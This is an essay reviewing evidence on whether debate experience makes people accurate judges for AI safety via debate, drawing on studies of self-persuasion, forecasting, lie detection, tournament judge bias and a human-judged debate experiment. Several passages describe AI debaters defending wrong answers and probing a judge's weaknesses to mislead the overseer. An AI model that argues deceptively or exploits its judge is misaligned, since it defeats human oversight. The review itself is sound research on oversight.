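The best evidence that competing can distort a person's beliefs comes from field experiments by Schwardmann and colleagues (*American Economic Review*, 2022). Debaters drew their sides at random, and after fifteen minutes of preparation the factual beliefs of the two sides differed by about 7 percentage points. The two groups held the same beliefs on average before they knew their sides, so the gap came from the assignment. The experiments covered 19 motions and debaters from 58 countries.

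The researchers also asked debaters how likely it was that teams on their side would win most of the other debates on the same motion. This measures confidence in the case itself, because a debater's own skill can't affect debates in other rooms. Before the debate, the two sides' answers differed by about 6 points. At the two online tournaments, the researchers asked again afterwards, and the gap was about 7 points before the debate and 8 after it, which is not a significant change. In a third test, debaters divided up to 10 euros between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion, choosing from nine possible splits. Before the debate, a debater's side made no significant difference to the choice. Afterwards, the two sides' choices differed by about a fifth of the step from one split to the next.

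These effects are modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation for both factual beliefs and confidence. On the second day of the online tournaments, the effect on factual beliefs was still about 80% as large as it had been right after the debates, even though the debaters had argued about other topics in between. That effect also varied a lot by topic, and was more than three times the average on a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism.

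Debaters become biased partly because they think of more arguments for their own side. During preparation, they came up with almost one more argument for it than against it. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 14% of the effect on factual beliefs and 44% of the effect on confidence. During the online debates, the average number of opposing arguments debaters could list rose from 2.8 to 3.5, but the gap in beliefs didn't clearly shrink. So knowing the other side's arguments isn't enough to correct the bias, and a judge with complete notes could still be biased.

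Contests may even reward self-persuasion. Judges gave slightly higher scores to debaters whose factual beliefs happened to match their side before the tournament. The evidence is weak, and Schwardmann and colleagues say it needs confirmation. If the effect is real, successful competitors will tend to be people who easily believe what they are saying.

The experiments included no non-debaters, but Schwardmann and colleagues compared their results with seven laboratory studies of people who had to argue for or promote something. The average effect among debaters was about a fifth of that in the laboratory studies. This is the closest thing to a comparison between debaters and other people, and it favours the debaters, but it isn't a fair test. The laboratory tasks, such as negotiating a settlement in an invented lawsuit, were quite different, and published laboratory effects tend to be too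 large. When other researchers repeated one of the lawsuit experiments, they found about half the original effect.

AI debaters also become more confident as they argue. After each speech, Prasad and Nguyen asked models to privately estimate their chance of winning. The average rose from 73% after the opening speeches to 83% after the closing ones, although two opponents' chances should average 50%. Even models told that they were debating an identical copy and that their chance was exactly 50% ended at 57%. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which human college debaters put their chances at 65% on average. A judge who asks either kind of debater how sure they are should expect an answer that is too high.

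The main weakness of the argument from self-persuasion is that judges aren't advocates. Nobody assigns them a side, and the tournament judges whom Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed had average factual beliefs between those of the two sides. These judges also expected the bias. They predicted that the two sides would differ by 10.5 points in factual beliefs and 7.7 points in confidence, and the actual gaps were 7.8 and 7.2. People who have spent years around debaters seem to know roughly how far advocates persuade themselves, which should help them give less weight to an advocate's sincerity.

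The danger is greater for someone who has recently argued about the question they are judging. Experimenters often use the same people as debaters and judges, as Michael and colleagues did in New York. Their judges hadn't read the story under debate, so they couldn't have argued about it beforehand. In experiments on public policy or science, where the same question can come up twice, experimenters would have to keep track of who had argued what, because a day's break between debating and judging would not be enough.

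## The case that other qualities matter more than debate experience

A third view is that the ability to tell which of two arguments is true is separate from debating skill. Some people who have never debated have it, and some debate champions don't. If so, a developer who wants accurate judges should test people on debates with known answers and keep those who do well, whatever their debate experience.

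Other qualities can matter more even if debate experience helps, as long as people differ much more within each group than the groups differ on average. Suppose, as an invented example, that debaters are right 72% of the time on average and other people 70%, and that accuracy in both groups has a standard deviation of 8 points. A randomly picked debater would then be more accurate than a randomly picked non-debater only 57% of the time, and one non-debater in six would be more accurate than three-quarters of the debaters. The evidence on how much people actually differ comes mainly from studies of forecasting and lie detection. It is all indirect, because none of the studies compared debaters with non-debaters.

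### The search for superjudges

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* proposed looking for "superjudges", people so hard to fool that an AI system's best strategy would be to tell them the truth. The analogy is to superforecasters, amateurs who predict world events better than many professionals.

Developers would first have to identify good judges. Experimenters can check verdicts against known answers, but AI debate is meant for questions that have none. The 2019 paper therefore suggested looking for other signs of a good judge, such as agreement with people who had more time to think. The ability to judge well would also have to carry over from subjects where someone can check the answer to subjects where no one can. Expertise often doesn't carry over, but skill at evaluating arguments might carry over better. If too few people have the ability, it would also have to be teachable.

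The search matters most if debate helps only judges above some threshold of ability, as the paper conjectured. We can calculate a threshold of this kind for majority voting. If eleven people decide independently, the majority is right about 75% of the time when each person is right 60% of the time, but only about 25% of the time when each is right 40% of the time. For debate, the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall below it on many of them.

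Wrong verdicts aren't always due to poor judging ability, as an informal trial at OpenAI showed. Two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science in front of a layperson, who misunderstood the question and chose the liar. The honest debater could easily have corrected the misunderstanding but didn't know about it. In a second debate, on a different question, the judge could ask questions throughout. That judge chose correctly, as did several people who later read the transcript.

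### How stable forecasting skill is

Superforecasters emerged from the Good Judgment Project, a research team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence agency. Volunteers estimated the probability of events such as Bashar al-Assad still being president of Syria on a given date. The tournament used Brier scores, which add up the squared differences between the probabilities and the outcomes, so lower is better. On a yes-or-no question, giving 75% to the correct answer scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125, while giving 50% to each answer always scores 0.5.

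Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, analysed the forecasts of 743 people on 199 questions over two years. They picked the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters on the first 25 questions, then followed both groups through the rest. Because some questions were harder than others, they measured each score in standard deviations from the average on that question. The two groups stayed 0.54 standard deviations apart on average, whereas the gap would have vanished if early success had been luck.

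Tests of personal qualities predicted accuracy less well. Intelligence and political knowledge each correlated with accuracy at 0.22, and a questionnaire on open-minded thinking at 0.10. A correlation of 0.22 implies that if Mellers and colleagues had chosen their top and bottom 100 by intelligence instead, the gap would have been only about 0.2. These correlations might be higher in a more varied group, since everyone in the tournament had a degree and the average forecaster did about as well as MIT students on a short reasoning test. Still, the results suggest that it is better to test people on the task itself than to choose them for qualities that ought to help.

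Some of the stability came from the forecasters' circumstances. The researchers had put some people in teams and given some of them training, and many stayed in the same condition for both years. Being in a team correlated with accuracy at 0.30, higher than any of the personal qualities. So a forecaster's early lead could be partly due to good teammates.

### Training and teams

For *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in teams, with or without about 45 minutes of training in probability. The training taught people to ask how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence. Teams also learned to criticise one another's reasoning constructively.

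Training and teamwork both improved forecasts. In the second year, the average Brier score in the middle two weeks of a question was 0.39 for untrained people working alone, 0.36 for trained people working alone, 0.32 for untrained teams and 0.28 for trained teams. Training also improved calibration, and its benefits lasted through each forecasting season of eight to ten months. That is a worthwhile gain from 45 minutes of training, and it makes years of debating look like an inefficient way to acquire better judgment, if they provide it at all.

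The superforecasters did best, with an average of 0.19. The researchers had taken the top 2% of forecasters from the first year and put them in five elite teams. Selection doesn't fully explain their scores, because they also had excellent teammates and worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. Frequent updating probably doesn't explain the whole difference either. In the first week of a question, when there had been less time to update, they scored 0.25, compared with about 0.4 for ordinary teams.

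### Where the analogy with forecasting fails

Forecasters eventually find out what happened, and the tournament recalculated their scores whenever a question closed, so they could see whether they were improving. In real use, a judge in an AI debate would get no such feedback and could go on making the same mistake for years. Experiments with known answers can provide feedback, but that helps only if the skill carries over to other questions. The tournament offers only modest evidence that skill carries over. People who did well on one region or type of question tended to do well on others, but every question was about politics or economics.

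Nobody chooses world events to fool forecasters, but in AI debate the systems will look for the judge's weaknesses, including those that no test has revealed. A person who is right 85% of the time against today's debaters may do much worse against a system that has practised on that person's verdicts. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* makes the related point that if the debaters in an experiment are unpractised, honesty may win only because they have not yet learned to lie well.

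### Professionals who listen for lies

In lie detection, someone is trying to mislead the person judging, and some people detect lies for a living. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports covering more than 24,000 people who judged whether others were lying. The statements typically lasted under a minute, and people judged them correctly about 54% of the time. They believed 61% of true statements and 53% of lies, so most of their errors came from believing lies.

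In 19 of the studies, professionals such as police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors assessed the same statements as other people. The professionals did very slightly worse, by 0.025 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.105 worse to 0.055 better. That interval rules out all but a tiny advantage for the professionals. Some earlier studies had reported that particular groups, such as Secret Service agents, were unusually good at detecting lies, but critics have called those results a statistical fluke, according to *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection*.

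Professional experience may have made people more suspicious instead. Across all the studies, professionals believed 52% of statements and other people believed 56%, though the difference was smaller and not statistically significant when both groups judged the same statements. Suspicion alone doesn't improve accuracy when half the statements are true. Former debaters who pride themselves on seeing through arguments could also be more suspicious without being more accurate.

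It isn't even clear that some people are better than others at this task. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* (2018) tested 123 people and found that their scores had a reliability of only 0.15, compared with 0.88 for the forecasters. Reliability measures how consistently a test ranks people, with 1 being perfect. As a rough rule, multiplying a person's lead over the average by the reliability estimates how much of that lead is skill. Someone who scores 20 points above average is probably about 18 points better than average if the reliability is 0.88, but only 3 points better if it is 0.15. With reliability that low, a search for the best judges would mostly find people who had been lucky on the test.

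The same study found a reliability of 0.94 for how easy each speaker was to read, which suggests that accuracy depends much more on who is speaking than on who is listening, though this comparison exaggerates the difference. Each speaker's score combined the verdicts of more than a hundred people, while the pattern of the listeners' scores suggests that each listener judged only about a dozen statements. A longer test would have ranked the listeners more consistently. There is also some evidence that listeners differ in skill, since Wright, Berry and colleagues found a correlation of 0.47 between lying well and detecting lies. A test with a reliability of 0.15 shouldn't have a correlation much above 0.39 with any other measure, so either their group game measured the skill better or their result was partly luck.

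Short training improves lie detection more than years on the job do. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) reviewed experiments that compared trained people with a control group and found that, across 30 studies, training raised accuracy by about a third of a standard deviation. Trained people caught more lies without believing fewer truths, so they hadn't just become more suspicious. Training worked best when it taught people to examine what speakers said. Training that relied on feedback had only a small effect, perhaps because people who learn they were wrong still don't know what they missed.

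### Legal judges

Legal judges do the professional work most like judging an AI debate, since they hear opposing sides and must decide between them. Their accuracy is hard to measure because most legal questions have no known answer. Predicting whether defendants will miss a court date or commit another crime is a partial exception, and *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on it.

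Statistical tools for predicting whether a defendant will miss court or reoffend are only moderately accurate. Given one defendant who will and one who won't, the pretrial tools in one review rated the right person as riskier between 64% and 73% of the time. Even so, studies comparing such tools with human predictions have had mixed results, so legal judges have no clear advantage over fairly simple formulas. Judges can consider things that the records leave out, such as signs of remorse, but irrelevant things, such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's own tiredness, may also influence them.

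Courts make it difficult for legal judges to learn from their mistakes. Judges may hear about it when someone they released reoffends, but they never find out when someone they kept in jail would have caused no trouble. A judge could therefore become more cautious over a long career without becoming more accurate. Tournament judges get even less feedback, since they never find out whether the winning side was right.

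### Whether these comparisons apply to AI debate

A judge in an AI debate usually reads a written argument, so they can't be misled by a speaker's nervous face. This removes a distraction, but the benefit is limited because it gives the judge no new evidence. Bond and DePaulo found that people were worst at detecting lies in silent video, but no better with written transcripts than with sound recordings.

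The more important difference is that an AI debate has an opponent. In most lie-detection studies, people heard a short statement that they couldn't check and that nobody contradicted. There may have been little in it for an expert to notice, so the professionals' poor results may reflect the task more than their ability. A debate is supposed to bring out the missing evidence, which may make judging easy. The expert interviewer in the study by Levine and colleagues, who was right about all 33 people, is an extreme example. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, only four of the 33 had cheated, and all four confessed during their interviews. Judging those four correctly took no special talent, and someone who believed everybody would still have been right 88% of the time.

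This objection weakens both the case for superjudges and the comparison with lie detection. Judging ability matters only when the evidence is present but the judge has to recognise it among plausible falsehoods. Almost anyone can judge a debate that makes the answer obvious, and even a superjudge has to guess when the important evidence is missing. We should expect many AI debates to fall between these extremes, because a system defending a wrong answer has a strong incentive to bury the evidence against it.

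To find out whether people differ reliably in this ability, researchers would have to give each person many debates with known answers and check whether the same people kept scoring highest. If one judge is right 75% of the time and another 65%, each would have to decide about 165 debates before the expected gap between their scores was twice its standard error. OpenAI's informal trials aimed for 15 to 20 minutes per verdict, and at that pace the test would take each judge 41 to 55 hours.

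## How consistent and impartial tournament judges are

If debate experience makes people impartial, experienced tournament judges should not be swayed by where a team comes from, who is speaking or how polished their English is. These things should still sway them if experience mostly teaches judges the tastes of their circuit. Tournament records contain thousands of decisions to test this on, but nearly all tournament judges have debate experience, so none of the studies below compares them with people who have none. A few come closest by comparing more experienced judges with less experienced ones.

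Judge bias is only one possible explanation for a gap in results between two groups of debaters. One group may debate better, or the groups may differ in who enters tournaments and keeps competing. The studies vary a lot in how well they separate these explanations.

### Judges from a team's own region

In *Rooting for the Home Team*, Falkenstien examined the early knockout rounds of two world championships, held in Manila and Berlin. Two of the four teams in each of these debates advance, so a team's average chance is 50%. When the panel had at least two judges from one team's region and none from another's, the first team advanced 64% of the time and the second only 20%.

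At Berlin, Falkenstien could also separate independent judges from institutional ones. The organisers choose independent judges for their experience of speaking and judging, and help pay for them to come. Universities bring institutional judges, who are often less experienced. A team with no judge from its own region advanced about 20% of the time when its opponents had two independent judges from theirs. Adding an institutional judge from the team's region raised this to 31%, while adding an independent one raised it to 50%.

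The more experienced judges had a larger effect on the results of teams from their own region. They weren't necessarily more biased, because panels discuss a debate before deciding and may listen more to senior members. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that experience removes regional preferences.

Falkenstien has good evidence against another explanation, that regions with strong teams also produce more judges. In 26 comparisons at Berlin, one team had two independent judges from its region and the other had one, and each group advanced exactly half the time. If stronger regions supplied more judges, the teams with two should have done better. The result also suggests that judges weren't deliberately voting for their own region, since two could have outvoted one. Falkenstien thinks judges find a familiar style more persuasive, and that a team with no judge to argue for it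 soon drops out of the discussion.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, though. The largest difference was in Berlin, where well-represented teams advanced 72% of the time and unrepresented ones 16%. This seems to rest on 25 cases of each kind, but the percentages given for the unrepresented teams' home regions fit a group of only 11 teams, so some teams must have been counted several times. That makes the statistical tests overstate the certainty of the result. More than half of the 11 came from North America, and the few from Europe and Australasia were mostly from countries with less success at debating, so the unrepresented teams may have been weaker. Falkenstien also argued that lower-seeded teams caused more upsets when they had a judge from their region, but that difference (40% against 25%) could easily be due to chance.

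### Gender and speaker scores

Judges at British Parliamentary tournaments rank the teams and score each speaker. Pierson (*Monash Debating Review*, 2013) collected 35,062 of these speaker scores from 13 European championships and one world championship. On average, men scored 1.2 points more per round than women, a gap far too large to be explained by chance.

Some of the gap between men's and women's scores comes from experience. Speakers scored about 1.8 points higher for each previous European championship they had attended, and men had attended more. But men would have needed to average two-thirds of a championship more than women to account for the whole gap, and the actual difference was well below that. Experience may explain more than these figures suggest, because attendance at one annual event is a crude measure of it. The difference in experience may also be partly a result of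 bias. Men were 17% more likely than women to return for another European championship, and if some women left because judges treated them unfairly, adjusting for experience would hide part of the unfairness.

Mixed-gender teams offer a closer comparison because both partners argue the same side in front of the same judges. Men on these teams outscored their female partners by only 0.2 points, which suggests that much of the overall gap comes from differences between teams rather than from judges treating partners differently. However, debaters tend to choose partners of similar standing. If judges do mark women down, a woman whose record matches her partner's may be the better speaker, so a small gap could hide a larger bias.

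Pierson knew which judges had given which scores at the 2013 European and world championships. She compared each judge's scores with those that other judges gave the same speakers, and tested whether the judge was relatively harder on men or on women. By chance alone, about 5% of judges should have shown an apparent preference, but 20% did at the European championship and 17% at the world championship. Seventeen judges attended both, and those who favoured one sex at the first championship tended to favour the same sex at the second.

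Tournament organisers had also rated each judge's skill from 1 to 9, and these ratings had no significant relationship with gender bias. This is one of the few direct tests of whether better-regarded judges are more impartial, but Pierson had few scores for each judge, so it could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The method also can't detect a bias that all the judges share, because it only compares them with each other. A better test would give judges identical speeches delivered by men and women, much as *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) varies the presentation of AI debates.

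### Random assignment of judges

Kryger, in an earlier issue of the *Monash Debating Review*, studied a tournament at Yale that randomly assigned judges to about 95 teams of Connecticut high school students. With random assignment, male and female judges should see debaters of similar ability, so any difference in how they score female debaters is probably due to the judges. Nearly all the judges were college students, with varying amounts of debate experience.

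In the opening round, male and female judges showed no significant difference in how they scored male and female debaters. The organisers then sent the more experienced half of the judges to second-round debates between first-round winners, and the less experienced half to debates between first-round losers. The experienced judges again showed no significant difference. Among the less experienced judges, a female debater with a year's experience scored about 1.03 points more from a male judge than from a female judge, while male debaters scored about the same from either. That is a big effect, since the middle half of scores in those debates spanned 1.7 points, from 24.0 to 25.7.

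Kryger suggested that inexperienced judges may rely more on subjective impressions, which would support the case for debate experience. But the gender effect being significant only among the less experienced judges doesn't show that the two groups differ. The estimated effect was 1.03 points for the less experienced judges and 0.19 for the more experienced ones, a difference of 0.84 with a standard error of about 0.66. Chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five. The two groups also judged different debaters, since one saw only winners and the other only losers. And although the effect appeared in the less experienced judges' scores, gender made no significant difference to which teams they voted for, and an AI debate depends on the verdict.

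These patterns vary across studies of American policy debate. In *Differences in Success and Participation Rates Based on Sex in Academic Debate* (2001), Trice analysed three large college tournaments a year for four years. Men were 7% more likely than women to win an extra debate, and Trice attributed at least part of this gap to sex rather than talent. Among the earlier studies Trice reviews, Bruschke and Johnson (1994) found that female judges gave lower scores to women arguing against the motion, especially women with a female partner. Male judges showed no such preference, but gave higher scores to teams of two men or two women than to mixed teams. However, two older studies found that mixed teams won more often.

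Bruschke and Johnson looked at debates between teams with similar records, and adjusted the scores for those records and for who won. This was a sensible way to allow for talent, but it limited what they could find. A team's record consists of earlier judges' decisions, so it includes any bias those judges had. Adjusting for who won also meant they could detect bias in the scores but not in the choice of winner.

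### Language and reputation

Debaters who speak English as a second language often say that judges confuse fluency with good reasoning. Buckley and Tedja surveyed 1,022 debaters of 35 nationalities about discrimination based on language, race, religion or nationality. A third said they had experienced it, as did 40% of those with English as a second language. Half agreed that judges tended to prioritize Western examples, and 32% admitted that they had discriminated against someone, intentionally or not.

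We can't use these figures to estimate how common biased decisions are. The survey spread through Facebook under the title "Experiences of discrimination in debating", which probably attracted people who had such experiences. It covered jokes and social exclusion as well as judging, and most debaters can't know why a judge voted against them. Still, the answers show that respondents disagreed about what judges should reward. Many thought it reasonable for fluent speakers to win more often, because debating is partly an exercise in public speaking, but rewarding fluency would be a serious error in judging an AI debate.

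Buckley and Tedja believe, from their years on the debate circuit, that older and more experienced judges make this mistake less often than moderately experienced judges from successful universities. Their survey didn't test this.

An institution's reputation may also influence judges. Veel analysed 188 debates from a Canadian tournament at McGill University in 2006 to test whether teams from four institutions with strong reputations (Toronto's Hart House, Queen's, Yale and MIT) won more often than their ability would predict. Veel measured ability by each team's average speaker scores from its other debates at the tournament. When only one team in a debate came from one of the four institutions, its chance of winning was about 27 percentage points higher than its ability would predict in one statistical model and 17 points higher in another.

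This apparently large bias could have an innocent explanation, because scores from five debates are a noisy measure of ability. Suppose two teams have the same average score, but one comes from a university whose teams are usually excellent. That team is probably somewhat better than its scores suggest, and the other somewhat worse, so we should expect the team from the stronger university to win more than half the time even if the judges are perfectly fair. Veel accepted that the reputation measure might reflect ability and warned against treating the result as proof of bias.

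*Summary for Debaters* describes a newer analysis that uses far more data, from 337 British Parliamentary tournaments held between 2020 and 2024. Judges in these tournaments rank the teams in each debate, which earns them from three points for first place to none for last, and also score each speaker. Critics had worried that speaker scores are more biased than rankings against people who speak English as a second or foreign language. After adjusting for how tournaments work, the analysis found almost no such difference, seldom more than one speaker point over a whole tournament.

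The adjustment matters because a tournament can disadvantage a group even if every judge is fair. After each round, organisers match teams with similar records, so strong teams soon meet and can lose points to each other. *Punished for Doing Well*, a paper from the same project, simulates tournaments with unbiased judges and finds that ranking by team points is substantially biased against stronger teams. At an event like the 2024 world championship, one type of strong team would miss the knockout rounds more than 40% of the time despite deserving a place. Researchers who compared only the results could mistake this for judges' prejudice.

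But the project compares speaker scores with team points, and the same judges award both. If a judge ranks a team too low because of the speakers' accents and also scores them too low, the two measures will agree and the analysis will show no bias. The result suggests that speaker scores aren't biased relative to rankings, but it doesn't show that either is fair. It also doesn't contradict Pierson, who looked at gender.

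### Political opinions

Parliamentary judges promise to have no prior view of the motion, but that promise is hard to keep when the motion is political. In *The "dirty slate"*, Gantt looked for political bias in existing tournament results and in a survey of how people perceived it, and found signs of it in both. Tournament results alone are hard to interpret. If the left-wing side of a motion wins more often, judges may lean left, but that side may also have better arguments, or debaters may know its arguments better because most of them lean left. To separate these explanations, researchers would need judges with different politics to decide the same debates.

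Perceptions can also be skewed, because people who lose have a reason to blame the judge. The survey could still help if it shows that judges expect politics to affect decisions, since they may then at least watch for it in themselves. It is unknown whether experienced judges do this better than new ones.

### Side and speaking order

Several studies found little sign that judges favour whoever speaks last or demand more proof from the side that proposes a change. Trice reviews a 1978 study of high school policy debate in which Rosen, Dean and Willis found no reliable difference between the two sides' chances of winning. Speakers who went second for their team did tend to receive better ranks, but teams may put their stronger speaker second.

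At the McGill tournament, the side proposing the motion won 43.6% of debates. Veel found that this disadvantage disappeared after adjusting for the strength of the teams and for how the proposing side used its time. The proposing side spoke last and could move a minute from its opening speech to its closing one. Teams that did this were about 21 percentage points less likely to win, the opposite of what we would expect if judges were easily swayed by whatever they heard last. These teams may have chosen a shorter opening because they had less to say, so the result doesn't prove that a longer closing speech hurts.

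The motion also affects the results. *Motion Statistics*, a page of results from a 2021 British Parliamentary tournament, gives the average points for each position over 26 debates on each motion. The overall average is always 1.5. On a motion about how to fund the media, the side in favour averaged 1.54 and the side against 1.46. In the next round, on whether US Supreme Court justices should be anonymous, the side in favour averaged 1.15 and the side against 1.85. If the teams were evenly matched, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

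The order of speeches was the same in both rounds, so order alone can't explain the change. Perhaps there are better arguments against anonymous justices, or perhaps the judges disliked the idea before they heard any arguments. The results can't distinguish between these explanations, and an experienced judge who felt sure they had decided only on the arguments might not be able to either.

### How often judges agree

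The most direct test of consistency is to have several judges watch the same debate and record their verdicts separately, then check how often the verdicts match. Few studies of this kind have been published. Panels at British Parliamentary tournaments discuss the debate before they rank the teams, so the results don't show what each judge first thought. *Inter-Judge Agreement*, a conference paper about two American national tournaments in 1990, examined judges who saw the same performances, but in individual speech contests rather than debates. It also described the literature on the subject as sparse.

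Researchers have more often compared judges with debaters. In *An examination of debater and judge perceptions in debate*, Weaver (1977) questioned 380 debaters and 95 judges at seven college tournaments. The two groups tended to see the decision differently. Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters come to overrate their own side's case, so we should expect such disagreement even if the judges were excellent. The disagreement therefore doesn't show that verdicts are arbitrary.

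There is better evidence that verdicts aren't arbitrary. Gist (1979), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Accuracy of Win-Loss Records, Speaker Rank Totals*, examined 929 debates from one season and found that both win-loss records and speakers' ranks predicted who would win. Neither would predict the winner if judges chose at random, so different judges must have been rewarding some of the same things. Those could include good arguments, but also confidence or a famous university.

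*Absolute Metrics and Ranking at Swiss Tournaments*, from the 337-tournament project, reports a similar result. Speaker scores from the early rounds predicted knockout results better than team points did, and correcting for how generous each judge was and how widely their scores varied improved the predictions further. So judges use the scale differently, but they agree enough for their scores to be informative. The paper calls the better predictor more "accurate", meaning only that it better matches the decisions of later panels.

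### Why agreement is not accuracy

Suppose two judges each decide the same 100 debates with known answers, and the more fluent side is right in 50 of them. Both judges vote for the more fluent side in 90 debates, and that side is right in 45 of these. They disagree about the other 10, and each is right in five. The judges agree 90% of the time, but each is right only 50% of the time, which is no better than chance.

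Correcting for chance agreement wouldn't reveal that two judges are making the same mistake. Cohen's kappa, the usual statistic for this correction, is zero when judges agree only as often as chance would predict and one when they always agree. If two judges agree 90% of the time and each votes for the first speaker's side half the time, chance would produce 50% agreement, and kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. Most researchers would call that strong agreement.

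If two judges agree on the winner in 90 of 100 two-sided debates, we still know almost nothing about their accuracy. In the 10 debates where they disagree, exactly one of them is right, which gives them an average of five correct verdicts each. In the other 90, they could both be right every time or both be wrong every time, so their average accuracy could be anywhere from 5% to 95%.

Debate experience could raise agreement among judges without raising their accuracy. WUDC publishes its manual partly to make judging more consistent, and people who have learned the same rules will tend to reach the same verdicts. A developer that picked judges because they agreed with one another might end up with a group of former debaters who all credit the same unanswered claim. A large and varied panel partly cancels out biases that differ from judge to judge, like the gender preferences Pierson found,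 but not a bias that all the judges learned from the same circuit.

Low agreement is more informative because it limits how accurate the judges can be. If two judges agree on only 60 out of 100 debates, at least one of them is wrong in each of the other 40. That makes at least 40 errors in 200 verdicts, so their average accuracy can't be higher than 80%. A tournament study that had judges vote separately could show that their verdicts are too inconsistent to be accurate, even on motions with no known answer.

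## How accurate competitive debaters are when the right answer is known

In the New York University experiment, where most of the judges were debaters and the questions had known answers, judges were right in 84% of the debates between people. However, Michael and colleagues report no comparison between judges with and without debate experience. The closest substitute is a comparison with similar experiments that recruited judges for reasons other than debate experience, but those experiments also differed in many other ways.

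### How the New York experiment worked

The participants were the 12 undergraduates from the debate team, six of the researchers, and a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. Three of those six researchers had at least a year of competitive debate experience.

The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Michael and colleagues used science-fiction stories averaging about 27,700 characters and kept only hard questions, which most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone got right with unlimited time. Each debate was between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one.

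Only the debaters could read the story. The judge first gave a probability for each answer, and then both debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. Each speech could have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story, and the software marked these quotations as genuine. After each round the judge could comment, ask questions and revise the probabilities, then either continue or end the debate. Nobody judged two questions about the same story, and judges learned the right answer after each debate.

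One debate was about *The Cool War*, in which a Russian spy called Pashkov sells small arms to some Cubans. The debaters disagreed about whether he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats or to make trouble for the Americans. After the opening statements, the judge put 70% on trouble for the Americans, wrongly complaining that the other side's evidence didn't mention arms. A round later, the judge admitted the mistake and moved to 60% for the scapegoat answer. The debater defending that answer then quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. The judge noted that the opponent "hasn't contested any of it" and ended at 99% for the scapegoat answer, which was correct.

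This judge missed a clear argument and would have been wrong if the debate had ended after one round. The judge also treated silence as a concession, as policy debate judges do, and here that helped the judge reach the right answer. In a consultancy on the same question, where an adviser defended the wrong answer, the judge chose wrongly.

### How the judges earned their scores

Judges competed for a place on a leaderboard, though their pay didn't depend on it. Their score for each debate was

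log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The best possible score is zero. A judge who continues twice and stops at 90% confidence scores log₂(0.9) − 0.1, or about −0.25, if right. If wrong, the judge gave the correct answer only 10%, and scores log₂(0.1) − 0.1, or about −3.42.

Judges get their best expected score under the rule by reporting what they believe. Before the penalty for continuing, a judge who thinks an answer has a 75% chance of being right has an expected score of −0.81 if they report 75%, but −0.94 if they exaggerate to 90%. Tournament judges don't give probabilities, so debate experience offers little practice at this part of the task.

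The penalty stops judges from prolonging a debate until they have seen most of the story. It is small enough that a judge at 90% confidence should continue if another round is likely to add about two percentage points. Judges often stopped too soon anyway. Michael and colleagues suggest that the effort of judging another round, which their rule didn't take into account, also discouraged judges from continuing.

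### What the judges achieved

Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies. The 10-point difference is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 points. Some debates shared a story, a question or a judge, so they weren't fully independent. The difference was still barely significant when the researchers allowed for differences between judges.

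The team added consultancy four months after it began collecting debates, when many judges had more practice with this kind of question. That practice should have helped them in consultancy, so it probably doesn't explain why they did better in debates. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancy.

Michael and colleagues estimated that a perfect judge would score about 92.5%, so the 84% is closer to the maximum than it looks. They based the estimate on ratings from debaters who had read the stories and thought some of the official answers were arguable or wrong.

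The judges were overconfident. When they were at least 95% sure in a human debate, they were right 88% of the time. This overconfidence lowered their scores. A judge who was right 84% of the time and always reported 84% would average −0.63 before the penalty, and −0.77 at worst after the penalty for 2.7 rounds. The judges averaged −0.89. In human consultancies they averaged −1.24, which is worse than the −1 they would have scored by answering "50%" at the start and stopping. The tournament judges surveyed by Schwardmann and colleagues were also overconfident, but neither study included non-debaters for comparison.

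When GPT-4 did the arguing, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, so having an opponent made no clear difference. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers: judges were right 87% of the time when it did so as a consultant, compared with 74% when it defended the right answer. Human consultants defending the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Current models argue far better than GPT-4, so these figures are weak evidence of how well debaters would judge them.

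### Whether the debaters rewarded rhetoric

If tournaments teach people to reward the better performance, we should see it in these judges' wrong verdicts. The percentages in the error table are consistent with 24 wrong verdicts in human debates. The researchers attributed two of these (8%) to the judge being persuaded by rhetoric and style, compared with nine to inattention and six to stopping after one round.

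The 8% figure probably understates the influence of style, because the table has a separate tag for judges who based their decision on superficial behaviour, and three verdicts received it. Rhetoric or style therefore contributed to between three and five of the 24 mistakes, depending on how far the tags overlap. Inattention contributed to more, which is evidence against the strongest version of the criticism, that debaters mainly vote for whoever sounds better.

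It doesn't rule out a weaker version. Two cases out of only 24 mistakes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 27%. The researchers tagged only wrong verdicts, so they would have missed any debate in which the judge was swayed by the better style but still reached the right verdict. The tags also depend on someone's reading of why a judge went wrong, and a judge who was swayed by one side's style may look as if they overlooked the other side's argument. Finally, speeches of 750 typed characters leave little room for performance, so a judge who resists rhetoric in them might still be swayed by a seven-minute speech.

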